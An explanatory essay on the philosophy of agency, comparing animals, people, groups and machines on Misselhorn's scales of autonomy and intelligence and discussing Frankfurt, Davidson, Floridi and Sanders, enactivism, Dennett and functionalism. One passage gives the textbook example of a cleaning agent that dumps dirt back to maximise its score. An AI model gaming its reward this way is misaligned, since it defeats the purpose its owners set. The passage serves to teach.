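# Autonomy and intelligence as two scales of agency: how animals, people, groups and machines compare, and why a chess program is an agent but not a moral one

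## What an agent is, and where the two scales come from

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers apply these terms to a person signing a contract, a dog fetching a stick, a company suing a supplier and, increasingly, a computer program. Some think a thing either has agency or lacks it, while others think agency comes in degrees, a position called the gradual view of agency. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, has developed one version of this view for machine ethics, the field that studies whether machines could make moral decisions and whether they should. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) distinguishes agents by their degree of autonomy, meaning how far they operate without outside intervention, and of intelligence, meaning roughly how well they process information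 and choose behaviour that suits a goal. She classifies animals, human beings, groups and some artificial systems this way, and counts a chess program as an agent but not a moral agent.

### Doing and happening

A person who walks down a flight of stairs does something, but if they trip and fall down the stairs, the fall happens to them, even though they end up in the same place. Much of the philosophy of action starts from this difference, and it is hard to say what the difference consists in.

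Misselhorn also starts there in her 2022 chapter, *Artificial Moral Agents*. She counts a very wide range of behaviour as action, from a spider walking across a table, at the low end, to human actions that involve intentionality (having mental states that are about something), self-consciousness and free will.

The spider comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper "The Problem of Action". Frankfurt compares a spider that moves its legs to get somewhere with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider is walking, and for Frankfurt the difference is that it guides its movement as it happens. He was arguing against theories that define the difference by what caused the movement beforehand. His human example is a driver who is content with the car's speed and direction as it coasts downhill, and so never touches the controls.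 This person is still driving because they are ready to step in.

The guidance also has to come from the agent, not just from a mechanism in the agent's body. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. This serves a purpose and the body regulates it, but the person does not widen them. Frankfurt concluded that action is not unique to humans, and that philosophers who base their account of action on human deliberation risk mistaking a special case for the whole.

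Frankfurt's spider example illustrates both of Misselhorn's scales, although Frankfurt was not proposing scales. A spider moved by strings is controlled from outside, so it has lost its autonomy. A free spider adjusts its movements to get across the table, and this modest fit between behaviour and goal is the beginning of intelligence.

### The standard view

Many philosophers start instead with a person who does something on purpose. On the standard view, an agent acts when mental states of the right sort cause and explain what it does. One of these states is a belief, which consists in holding something true. The other is a pro-attitude, typically a desire, which favours bringing about something that is not yet the case. In Misselhorn's example, she goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has a copy. Neither the desire nor the belief alone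 would lead her to go there.

The "standard view" is a later combination of several philosophers' ideas. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that passion, never reason alone, moves people to act. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), picked out intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where the answer gives the person's reason for acting. The person who tumbled down the stairs can mention the loose carpet but has no such reason to give. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), added the claim that the belief and the pro-attitude must cause the action. Anscombe did not accept that addition, so the founders of the view did not all share it.

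Suppose it is raining, and the reader going into the library wants to get dry as well as get the book. She has two good reasons to go in, but she may have gone in only for the book. Both reasons make sense of what she did, so making sense of it isn't enough to identify the real one. Davidson argues that the real reason is the one that caused her to go in.

Davidson also accounted for things people do without meaning to. The reader wears down the soles of her shoes on her way to the library. She had no reason to wear them down, but for Davidson she is still the agent of it, because what she did was intentional under at least one description, walking to the library. Misselhorn notes that some versions of the theory add an intention to the belief and the desire. People have many desires they never act on, and the intention determines which ones take effect and includes some plan for acting on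 them.

This account fits adult humans better than it fits spiders. If an agent must have beliefs and desires that cause its behavior, we have to settle whether a spider believes anything before we can say whether it acts. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would rule out spiders, dogs and even one-year-old children. Less demanding theories of belief exclude fewer creatures, but what counts as an agent still depends on which theory of belief we accept.

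### Functional views

Another family of views defines an agent as anything that takes in information, responds to it and pursues some goal, whether or not it has a mind. Computer scientists wrote many such definitions in the 1990s, when "software agents", programs that did tasks such as gathering information or filtering email for a user, were popular. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) collected ten of these definitions, along with a list of frequently asked questions whose compilers declined to define the term. Franklin and Graesser found no general agreement and suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its writer had in mind.

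In the best-known definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, something counts as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its environment and effectors to act on that environment. Franklin and Graesser objected that this depends entirely on what counts as the environment. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

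Franklin and Graesser's own definition is stricter. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later by how it acts. This excludes the payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops. It also excludes a spelling checker that the user calls up, but it might include one that watches the user type and corrects errors immediately. Thermostats and bacteria both qualify. Franklin and Graesser foresaw this and accepted it ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"), but they admitted that a class this large is not much use until it is divided into smaller ones.

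Davidson's version of the standard view excludes animals that seem plainly to be doing things, while a bare functional definition puts the thermostat in the same class as the schoolteacher. Avoiding these problems is a good part of the appeal of the gradual view. If agency comes in degrees, a low requirement for being an agent is less of a problem, because calling a thermostat an agent leaves open how much agency it has. But defenders of the gradual view then have to specify what the degrees measure.

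### Misselhorn's scheme

Misselhorn's minimum condition for agency is interactivity, meaning that an agent and its environment can act upon each other. She takes this condition from a 2004 article by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders on the morality of artificial agents. Interactivity is not sufficient, since a boulder in a river diverts the water and the water wears down the boulder, but neither is an agent. An agent also has some autonomy and some intelligence, both of which vary in degree and type.

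A system is autonomous in the sense used here if it acts in a given situation without a human operating or directly controlling it, even if humans wrote its program. This sense is unrelated to Kant's, in which autonomy means giving oneself the moral law. Misselhorn (2018), in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (Basic Questions of Machine Ethics), gives the robotic vacuum cleaner as a minimal case, since it moves around the room without anyone steering it. Floridi and Sanders list adaptability as a condition of agency, alongside interactivity and autonomy. Misselhorn instead counts it as a higher degree of autonomy, but grants that the difference may be only one of terminology.

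In the chapter, intelligence is the ability to reason about some domain, so types of intelligence differ by domain. Reasoning about chess positions is one type, and reasoning about what one owes to other people is another. Moral reasoning distinguishes a moral agent from other agents. A system can have a good deal of one type of intelligence and none of another, so a chess program can be an agent without being a moral one.

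Misselhorn derives levels of agency from the two dimensions. Her examples are goal-directed agents, intentional agents (those with states such as beliefs and desires), agents with higher-order intentionality (those with attitudes about attitudes, such as a wish to be rid of a desire) and persons. These names mostly mark steps in what goes on in an agent's mind, and none refers to how free the agent is from outside control. A system should be able to rank high on one dimension and low on the other, but this list reads more like a single ranking. Misselhorn also gives no figure for the "certain amount" of each that an agent needs, so it remains unclear whether a thermostat is an agent.

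### The history of the two scales

The 2022 essay and the 2022 chapter point to different origins for the two dimensions. In the essay, Misselhorn attributes them to philosophical action theory. In the chapter, she illustrates the view with a definition from the software industry, which she found in Franklin and Graesser's collection. The definition describes the "MuBot" agent and comes from an online white paper by Sankar Virdhagriswaran of the company Crystaliz. The white paper was about mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another. Virdhagriswaran defined an agent by its ability for "autonomous execution" and its ability to perform "domain oriented reasoning".

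In her chapter, Misselhorn slightly misquotes Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, writing that the term "agent" stands for two orthogonal "entities". The printed and web versions of the paper both have "two orthogonal concepts". The original wording suits her purpose better, because a pair of scales requires two ways of describing one thing, whereas two entities would be two things, perhaps two components inside the agent.

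In the definition, autonomy and intelligence are "orthogonal", meaning that they vary independently and you can't infer one from the other. If that is right, a system could run unsupervised for weeks while hardly reasoning at all, and another could reason well but do nothing until somebody asks it to.

The two scales may not be independent. In the chapter, Misselhorn treats learning and flexibility as a higher degree of autonomy, but in the 2018 book she lists learning and adjusting to new situations among the marks of intelligence. A system that begins to learn would then move up both scales at once. The scales do vary independently at the low end, as the vacuum robot shows, but their independence higher up needs an argument, which a definition from a white paper does not provide.

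The MuBot definition names two abilities but, unlike Misselhorn's scheme, does not mention degrees. Franklin and Graesser did not add any when they discussed it. They commented on its content only to say that autonomous execution is clearly central to agency. Their own definition requires agents to be autonomous, and it counts anything that pursues its own agenda as autonomous. They then proposed sorting agents by any number of features, such as whether they learn, communicate or move between machines. The resulting taxonomy has one dimension per feature and does not include the two graded scales.

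*Moral Machines* (2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, which Misselhorn discusses at length, is a closer model for the layout. It places machines on two graded dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot scores high on autonomy and low on ethical sensitivity, while a program that teaches medical ethics scores the reverse. Replacing ethical sensitivity with intelligence in general gives very nearly Misselhorn's scheme, though she does not describe her scheme as derived from theirs.

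Misselhorn had earlier defined agency differently. According to Sombetzki (2016), a German survey of robot ethics titled *Roboterethik*, her 2013 text used two criteria, self-origination (or autonomy) and acting for reasons. Sombetzki contrasts this with the work of John Sullins and Patrick Lin, who define autonomy negatively, as the absence of outside compulsion or direct outside control. Misselhorn also required that internal factors determine the action and that the agent have some control over those factors. Loh, a later article also titled *Roboterethik* by the same author under a new surname, explains that the agent must determine the action itself but need not be free from causes. It matters little whether the agent got its reasons from upbringing or from programming.

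The old and new definitions of autonomy agree only in part. The 2022 essay defines autonomy as operating independently of external intervention, which is only the negative half of the older definition. A wind-up toy crossing the floor meets this condition because nobody is touching it, though it would have failed the older one because it doesn't control the spring inside it. Some of the positive half survives in the 2022 chapter, where a system reaches a higher degree of autonomy once it can change its own mode of operation. This was previously part of the minimum requirement.

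The other criterion, acting for reasons, similarly became a scale of intelligence. On the standard view, taken at face value, a system either acts for reasons or does not. In the essay, Misselhorn requires only that a system's behaviour be directed at a goal and suited to reaching it, so acting for reasons occupies the upper part of the scale. In the chapter, she stays closer to the old wording and goes straight from domain-oriented reasoning to the pair of belief and pro-attitude. The spider may well fail a test of acting for reasons, but it still has a place on a scale of intelligence.

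A 2015 chapter on collective agency supplied the list of levels from goal-directed agents to persons. The introduction to the 2018 book announces a gradual approach to moral agency in particular, and the 2022 essay cites the book for the gradual view of agency in general. Misselhorn (2024) still uses the software vocabulary, with the word "moral" added to the MuBot pair. According to *Machine Ethics in Care*, an explicit moral agent, a system that recognises morally relevant information and decides on the basis of it, needs some capacity for "autonomous domain-oriented moral reasoning and execution".

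### The four kinds of being

The essay counts various types of animals, human beings, group agents and some kinds of artificial systems as agents. Franklin and Graesser cite the sea squirt as an animal that acts for only part of its life, since it swims about as a larva and later fixes itself to a rock. Group agents are organised collectives with aims and judgements of their own, such as a company or a court, so a queue at a bus stop does not count. Among artefacts, a hammer is not an agent because it has no autonomy, while the vacuum robot has at least a little. Philosophers drew the standard view from human beings, but not all humans are at the top of both scales. An infant reaching for a spoon, a sleepwalker and a judge writing a verdict are far apart on them.

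## Autonomy: operating without outside control

Misselhorn's minimal case of autonomy is a robotic vacuum cleaner, which works without "permanent human supervision and control". The owner still sets the timer and empties the dust container, but this involvement isn't permanent. It doesn't reduce the robot's autonomy, because the definition is about who controls the robot while it is cleaning.

The definition is less clear about people who could intervene but don't. Suppose the owner watches the robot with a thumb on the stop button but never presses it. Frankfurt's coasting driver stayed in control of the car by being ready to step in. By the same reasoning, the owner has some control over the robot, even if it seems as autonomous as it would be in an empty house. The owner has less control than the driver, since the button can only stop the robot, not turn it. A bystander therefore seems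 to reduce a machine's autonomy to the extent that they could change what it does in time to make a difference. If so, a video of the robot cleaning can't show how autonomous it is, because it doesn't show who could have stepped in.

### Kant's autonomy and personal autonomy

"Autonomy" began as a political term for the right of states to run their own affairs. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, dates its use for individual people, at least in English, to the nineteenth century. One of the earliest examples, from 1803, concerns bank customers, who keep their autonomy because they can take their business to a rival.

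Kant used "autonomy" in a more demanding sense. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he contrasted it with heteronomy, which is obedience to an outside authority such as a religious precept. Kant's autonomy is a property of a will, so a vacuum robot, which has no will, can't have it.

In current moral and political philosophy, individual autonomy usually means being one's own person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains this as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting outside forces. Darwall divides the territory more finely, into four kinds of self-rule:

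- Personal autonomy: the agent's most cherished values determine what they do.
- Moral autonomy: the agent chooses in line with their own moral convictions.
- Rational autonomy: the agent acts on what they believe to be the weightiest reasons.
- Agential autonomy: the behaviour is a genuine action, so we can attribute it to the agent.

For Darwall, other people can interfere with someone's self-rule by making their choices for them, and so can barriers in the person's own mind. A man alone at home who cannot stop washing his hands has all the autonomy that Misselhorn's scheme measures, because nobody is controlling him, but his compulsion has taken away much of his personal autonomy. Conversely, a learner driver who badly wants a licence is acting on her own values when she takes every turn her instructor calls out, even though the instructor is choosing the route.

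Agential autonomy cannot serve as a test for agency, because its definition assumes that we know which behaviour is genuine action. Loh, who applies Darwall's four kinds of autonomy to machines, suggests a more concrete substitute, the ability to change one's internal states without an outside stimulus. Loh thinks that machines can have an equivalent of agential autonomy in this sense. They could also have an equivalent of rational autonomy if algorithms represent the weightiest reasons, but personal and moral autonomy will, on Loh's view, remain human for a long time. Weighing reasons well is closer to what Misselhorn calls intelligence, so the kind of autonomy that matters here is the ability to change state without a stimulus.

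### From remote control to new goals

Household cleaning robots can have different degrees of autonomy. A person steers the least autonomous kind with a remote control. A robot running a fixed program needs no steering, but it cleans in the same stripes every day and pushes against any chair left in its way. An adapting robot has sensors, so it goes around a chair after bumping into it and makes a second pass over a dirty patch. Its rules stay the same, so if the chair is still there the next day, the robot will bump into it again.

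A cleaning robot that learns changes its own rules. After a week it has a map with a chair on it, and it starts in the kitchen because the crumbs are there. Loh describes a real robot, Cog, which tried pushing a toy car from various sides. The car did not roll when pushed sideways, and after several attempts Cog pushed it only from the front or the back, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

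At the top of the scale, a robot would acquire new goals, rather than only learn better ways to reach old ones. For example, it might start watering the plants without being asked. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) insist that outside observers set the standard by which an agent succeeds or fails.

People can easily mistake an agent's new method for a new goal. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning agent whose score is the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise this score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back onto it and cleaning it again. The robot would still be pursuing the goal its designers gave it, though its owner might well conclude that it had developed a strange purpose of its own.

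### Changing state and changing the rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define their three criteria for being an agent by how a system passes from one state to another. The vacuum robot's states might include cleaning, turning and returning to its charging dock. A transition rule, f, determines which state comes next:

next state = f(current state, input)

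Interactivity is the ability to change state in response to a stimulus. When a cleaning robot's bumper touches a chair leg, it switches from cleaning to turning. Autonomy is the ability to change state without a stimulus, because the current state alone determines the next one. After forty minutes the robot's internal timer runs out and it heads for the dock, although nothing in the room has changed. Adaptability is the ability to change the rule that takes it from one state to the next, as when the robot switches from starting in the hall to starting in the kitchen.

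Even simple systems can be autonomous in this sense. A swinging pendulum, for example, keeps changing state with nobody pushing it. An ordinary thermostat is not autonomous, because it only responds to the temperature. Floridi and Sanders therefore don't count it as an agent, though Franklin and Graesser were willing to.

Whether a system meets the criteria also depends on what the observer keeps track of, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. They illustrate this with Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads in it stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a win, adds more of the same colours, so good moves become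 more likely.

Someone watching a single game would see Menace respond to its opponent and choose its own moves, but would not see it learn, so it wouldn't count as an agent. Over a whole tournament they would also see it change the way it plays, so it would meet all three criteria and count as an agent. If they opened the matchboxes, they would find that the beads are part of the machine's state, and that the rule for drawing a bead and adjusting the beads after the game never changes. At that level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

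Misselhorn gives no argument for counting adaptability as more autonomy instead of as a separate condition, but the example of Menace suggests one. Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as a system's ability to change its own state. If a system stores its rules as part of its state, changing those rules is another way of changing its state. On this view, a robot that rewrites its cleaning rules is more autonomous than one that obeys a timer, because it can change more of itself.

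The difference affects what counts as an agent. Floridi and Sanders require all three criteria, so a vacuum robot with fixed rules is not an agent for them, however long it runs by itself. Neither is a chess program that learns nothing from its games. Misselhorn can count both as agents with little autonomy. If agency comes in degrees, that is the better result, since it would be odd for agency to begin only once a system can learn.

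*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that the designer's view should count for more than the user's. On that view, a machine that runs on a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This argument concerns moral agency, so such a machine could still be an agent.

### Three measures and four machines

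So far "autonomous" has meant either that nobody intervenes or that the system's own internal states determine what it does. Russell and Norvig instead call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. They note that people also use the word for a vehicle that no human is directly controlling, and they say their own meaning is stronger.

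Russell and Norvig give the example of a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer somehow knew about the trip and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment, the clock would show the right time on arrival. They would credit the intelligence to the designer, not the clock.

Russell and Norvig don't think responding to the surroundings is enough for autonomy either. They describe an agent that chooses each move by looking up everything it has perceived so far in a giant table, which for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Although this agent takes its whole history into account, they say it has no autonomy at all, because the designer worked out the best responses in advance.

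They find the same weakness in insects. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and repeats the check, even after dozens of interruptions. She notices each time that the caterpillar has moved, but never learns that her plan is failing.

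The table shows the scores of four machines on the three measures. The drone has a human pilot and software that keeps it steady in the wind. One vacuum robot follows fixed rules, while the other learns where dirt will appear.

| | Freedom from intervention | Determination by internal states | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound-up clock | High between windings | High: the spring and gears fix every movement | None |
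| Piloted drone | Low: the pilot steers throughout | Low: it only steadies itself | None |
| Vacuum robot with fixed rules | High while cleaning | Medium: walls and furniture trigger many of its turns | None |
| Learning vacuum robot | High while cleaning | Medium, but what it has learned also shapes its route | Considerable |

The clock is the most difficult case. It scores the same as the robots on freedom from intervention and higher than them on determination by internal states, because it has no sensors and nothing in the room can affect it. If we measure autonomy by how little the outside world influences a system, a system becomes less autonomous whenever it starts responding to its surroundings, which can't be what we want from a scale of agency.

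Misselhorn's older definition, which required some control over the internal causes of one's actions, avoids this result. It puts the clock at the bottom, for the same reason it excluded the wind-up toy, and puts the learning robot at the top because that robot can change some of its own rules. But internal determination in this sense gives nearly the same ranking as learning does.

As another refinement, Loh proposes looking at how much leeway an algorithm has. Some algorithms always follow the same steps to the same result, some can vary the steps but not the result, and some can vary both. Loh suggests that machines running mainly on the most flexible algorithms belong in a higher class, and connects this leeway with the ability to learn. But leeway alone is a poor guide to autonomy. A robot that turns at a random angle whenever it hits a wall has more leeway than one that always turns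 right, but it has no more control over itself, because chance picks the angle.

A system can also have either learning or freedom from intervention without the other. If the drone had flight software that improved with every flight, it would score well on learning even though the pilot still steered it. The clock runs unattended but learns nothing. Which of them is more autonomous depends on the measure. This is a problem for a single scale that ranks learning above running unsupervised, since the learning drone has reached the higher step without the lower one.

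Learning is the right measure for Russell and Norvig, who are interested in whether a system will cope when its designer has guessed wrong about its surroundings. Misselhorn's definition of autonomy is about who controls the system, and we need to look at intervention to find that out. It would therefore be clearer to measure autonomy by freedom from intervention and to record learning separately.

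### Independent of whom, and in what

Engineers often define an autonomous system as one that can change its states and rules independently. Tomczyk (2024) complains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that they seldom specify what "independently" means. The complaint is fair, because every system depends on something. A vacuum robot steers itself, but it relies on its owner to empty it, a power company to supply electricity and perhaps the manufacturer's servers to store its map.

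The robot vacuum is also only partly independent. The owner decides when it cleans and which rooms it may enter, while the robot determines its route. If there is a ladybird on the carpet, the robot will vacuum it up without making any decision about it. Misselhorn mentions a prototype with an added ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. The prototype isn't necessarily freer from human control than the standard model, but its program makes one more kind of decision while running.

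In "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two things that engineers often conflate: self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, or the ability to take care of oneself. A vacuum robot that roams the house until it gets stuck on a sock is self-directed but not very self-sufficient. A drone that could complete its whole flight alone, but whose operator insists on flying it by hand, is self-sufficient but not very self-directed. Its operator could make it more self-directed by letting go of the controls, without improving the drone. Misselhorn's definition measures self-directedness, so a machine's score can depend as much on what people let it do as on what it is able to do.

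### The enactivist objection

Some critics think none of these measures captures real autonomy. Enactivists hold that minds arise from the activity of bodies in their surroundings, not from computation over inner representations. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions for a genuine agent: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

To have individuality, a system must mark itself off from its environment. A living cell does this by continually producing its own parts, including the membrane around them. A robot does not, because people decide what belongs to it. For example, whether a vacuum robot includes its charging dock depends on what we find convenient. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on.

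Floridi and Sanders also have difficulty with an agent's boundaries. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three of their criteria for agency. If so, the criteria can pick out part of an animal as easily as the whole.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether an agent is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying. They settle on a weaker idea, which they express in three equations:

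dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each affect how the other changes. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, and p for the conditions that the agent can alter. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes p during some period T, while the environment typically does not change p. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls off it, but the diver's own muscles started the fall.

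Normativity requires a system to act according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but don't serve any of the person's norms, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth is met, but the cat is acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It produces itself, drives its own movement, and will die if it doesn't get enough food.

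The vacuum robot may satisfy interactional asymmetry, but it fails the other two conditions. A clean floor matters to the owner, but nothing happens to the robot if the floor stays dirty. Russell and Norvig would agree, since they say that the standard of success comes from outside, but they see nothing wrong with that. For enactivists, it means that the robot has no goals of its own and is not really an agent.

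Some enactivists do not require an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk argues that non-biological processes could produce it. She expects that an artificial system with this organisation would function exactly like an organism. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2008) derives two design principles for AI from the enactivist requirements, but describes them as a significant challenge to current methods.

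The enactivist view also allows for degrees of autonomy. Tomczyk reports that some enactivists think a system becomes more autonomous as its internal processes and its interactions with the world grow more complex. Di Paolo treats self-production as all or nothing, but thinks that adaptivity, the ability to improve one's situation when conditions turn bad, comes in degrees. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a line from self-maintaining protocells (very simple precursors of living cells) to human autonomy.

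### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a state or capacity by what it does rather than what it is made of. Misselhorn explains that a machine's state can be functionally equivalent to a human belief or desire if it plays an analogous role in the machine. A functionalist can say the same about norms. If a robot checks the floor against a stored standard and keeps working until the floor meets it, the standard guides the robot's behaviour as a norm would. This holds whoever put the standard there, since people also get many of their norms from parents and teachers.

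Barandiaran and colleagues answer the point about parents by accepting that norms can come from society, provided that the individual takes them on and that success or failure makes a difference to the individual. They also allow norms that sustain a psychological or cultural way of life rather than a body. But this concession also helps the functionalist, because if a norm can belong to someone without serving their physical survival, it is harder to see why a machine's norms would have to serve the machine's own survival.

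The functionalist position also has a weakness. Misselhorn grants that whether a machine counts as a moral agent in the functional sense depends partly on human purposes and interpretations. Enactivists could reply that they object to exactly this dependence, since something should not need anyone's interpretation to be an agent.

The two sides would disagree even about a vacuum robot that returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks much like the bacterium swimming towards food. An enactivist will point out that a robot with a flat battery stays unharmed until someone charges it, while a starved bacterium falls apart and cannot be restarted. A functionalist can accept this difference and still ask why it should affect whether anyone was steering the robot to its dock. On Misselhorn's definition it doesn't, so the robot still has a low degree of autonomy, even if its goals belong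 to its owner.

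## Intelligence: from pursuing a goal to acting for reasons

When the vacuum robot's battery runs low, it heads for its dock, and if a suitcase blocks the hall, it finds another way round. This behaviour suits the goal of recharging, whoever that goal belongs to. The second scale, intelligence, runs from behaviour this simple to people who act for reasons and can ask whether those reasons are good. Misselhorn names some levels on this scale, from goal-directed agents to persons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, explains more exactly what they require, although he spreads them over several separate dimensions of agency.

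### From goals to reflection

In Dung's minimal sense, a system has a goal if it reaches the same state from many different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Bacteria have goals in this sense because they reliably move away from harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it gives correct answers without seeking out or maintaining any state. Supposing that it wants to be right therefore doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

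The next step up is goal-directed control, in which a system chooses an action based on what it leads to and how much that outcome is worth. A system acting from habit, by contrast, has learned that an action tends to be rewarded in a certain situation, but it does not represent what the action brings about.

Suppose a cleaning robot has to choose between the kitchen and the hall. It finds crumbs on eight out of ten visits to the kitchen and dust on five out of ten visits to the hall. Its settings make crumbs worth 10 points and dust worth 6. Under goal-directed control, the robot stores these figures separately and multiplies them when it has to choose:

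kitchen: 0.8 × 10 = 8

hall: 0.5 × 6 = 3

Under habitual control, the robot stores only a score for each action, built up from past rewards: about 8 for going to the kitchen and 3 for going to the hall. Under either kind of control it goes to the kitchen, so nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them. Then the owner gets a dog, decides that the dog can deal with the crumbs, and lowers the crumbs' worth to 2. The goal-directed robot now calculates a value of 1.6 for the kitchen and goes to the hall the same day. The habitual robot keeps going to the kitchen until enough poor rewards have lowered its score of 8.

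People use both kinds of control. Someone who has just changed jobs may drive halfway to the old office before noticing the mistake.

A robot can represent outcomes without having beliefs. Dung borrows conditions for having beliefs from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its goals that the system can use the same information for different goals. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties. Finally, the system must be able to revise the information when it gets new evidence. A robot that uses one map to clean, find its dock and look for a lost sock comes closer to having beliefs than a robot with a separate set of directions for each job.

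The highest level of the scale is reflection on one's own reasons. Halfway to the library, the reader who wants *Anna Karenina* remembers that she has an exam in the morning and wonders whether wanting a novel is a good enough reason to be out. She is now thinking about her reason as a reason, and she can endorse it or turn back. Dung holds that having beliefs and being able to reflect in this way are together enough for acting for reasons in the full sense, though he leaves open whether something else could also be enough. The ability counts even when it isn't being used, so people who put up an umbrella without reflecting can still be acting for a reason.

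### Dennett's intentional stance

For a machine to act for a reason, something about it has to count as believing and something as wanting. Daniel Dennett's requirement for this is very low. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would trace the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, we would follow the program and assume that every part works as it should. If the program is too complicated for that, we can take the intentional stance. We credit the computer with a goal, such as winning, and with information about the board, and then work out the most rational move.

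We do the same with animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go to the cheese, even if we have never studied mice.

Dennett thinks it is misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. We could call them "information" and "goals" instead and make the same predictions. Anyone who refuses to treat the computer this way will probably lose to it.

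On this account, whether something has beliefs seems to depend on who is looking at it. Dennett's article describes a thing as an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it. A being that could calculate the physics of a whole mouse would not need the intentional stance to predict it, but it would be strange if the mouse lost its beliefs whenever that being was watching. Dung avoids this problem by holding that the patterns in the behaviour are objective and that we notice them by taking the stance.

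Another problem is that the intentional stance leaves out what goes on inside a system. One robot might find its dock with a map of the house, while another follows a wire under the carpet. We could predict both by supposing that they want to recharge and believe that the dock is in the hall. Dennett could reply that this stops working for the second robot once a suitcase is on the wire. But the first robot can get around the suitcase because it has a map, which the intentional stance does not mention.

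Wong draws a matching distinction between two approaches to agency in *Interrogating artificial agency*. Researchers who take the behavioural approach are like field biologists who meet a new species and can observe only its behaviour. Those who take the architectural approach, like physiologists, ask what kind of internal organisation makes action possible.

### Functional equivalence and quasi-beliefs

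Functionalists take the architectural approach. They hold that whether a machine has the equivalent of a belief depends on what role a belief plays in a person. Misselhorn distinguishes several versions of functionalism, which describe that role differently.

Machine functionalism equates a mind with a machine that we can describe in a table of conditionals of the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I₁, it produces output O₁ and goes into state S₂". For example, if a vacuum robot is cleaning and receives a low-battery signal, it turns towards the dock and goes into its returning state. The theory defines a mental state by its place in the table.

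Analytic functionalism takes the roles of mental states from everyday talk about the mind. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that seeing rain produces and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Psycho-functionalism takes the roles from scientific psychology, which may go down to the level of neurons. A delivery robot that detects rain and closes its lid fits the everyday description quite well, but it may have nothing in common with what psychologists discover about human belief. Whether the robot is functionally equivalent to a person depends on which version of functionalism we use.

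Jerry Fodor's standard for having beliefs is especially demanding. He thought that mental processes are computations over structured symbols in a "language of thought". Anyone who can think that the sock is on the rug can also think that the rug is on the sock, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. A robot with a single unstructured state for each situation might handle socks well and still have no beliefs by this standard.

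Misselhorn thinks that Dennett's standard is too easy for machines to meet and Fodor's is too hard. Dennett's view also gives engineers little guidance, since it treats the machine as a black box. She proposes a middle position based on what she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, internal states that play the same role as beliefs and desires but involve no conscious experience. They are about things only in a derived way, through the machine's programmers and users.

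The prefix "quasi-" comes from Kendall Walton, who called our pity for Anna Karenina a quasi-emotion because it feels like pity, but we don't believe that Anna exists. In machines, by contrast, the state performs its function without the feeling.

By Misselhorn's standard, the robot with the map has a quasi-belief about the dock, and the robot on the wire probably does not. Engineers could check this by examining the machine, so quasi-beliefs are more useful for a scale than Dennett's stance. Their derived meaning is harder to defend. If the map is about the house only because people take it to be, then quasi-beliefs also depend on someone's interpretation. Misselhorn can reply that only their meaning depends on interpretation, because the map would steer the robot around the suitcase even if nobody looked at the map.

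### Searle's Chinese Room

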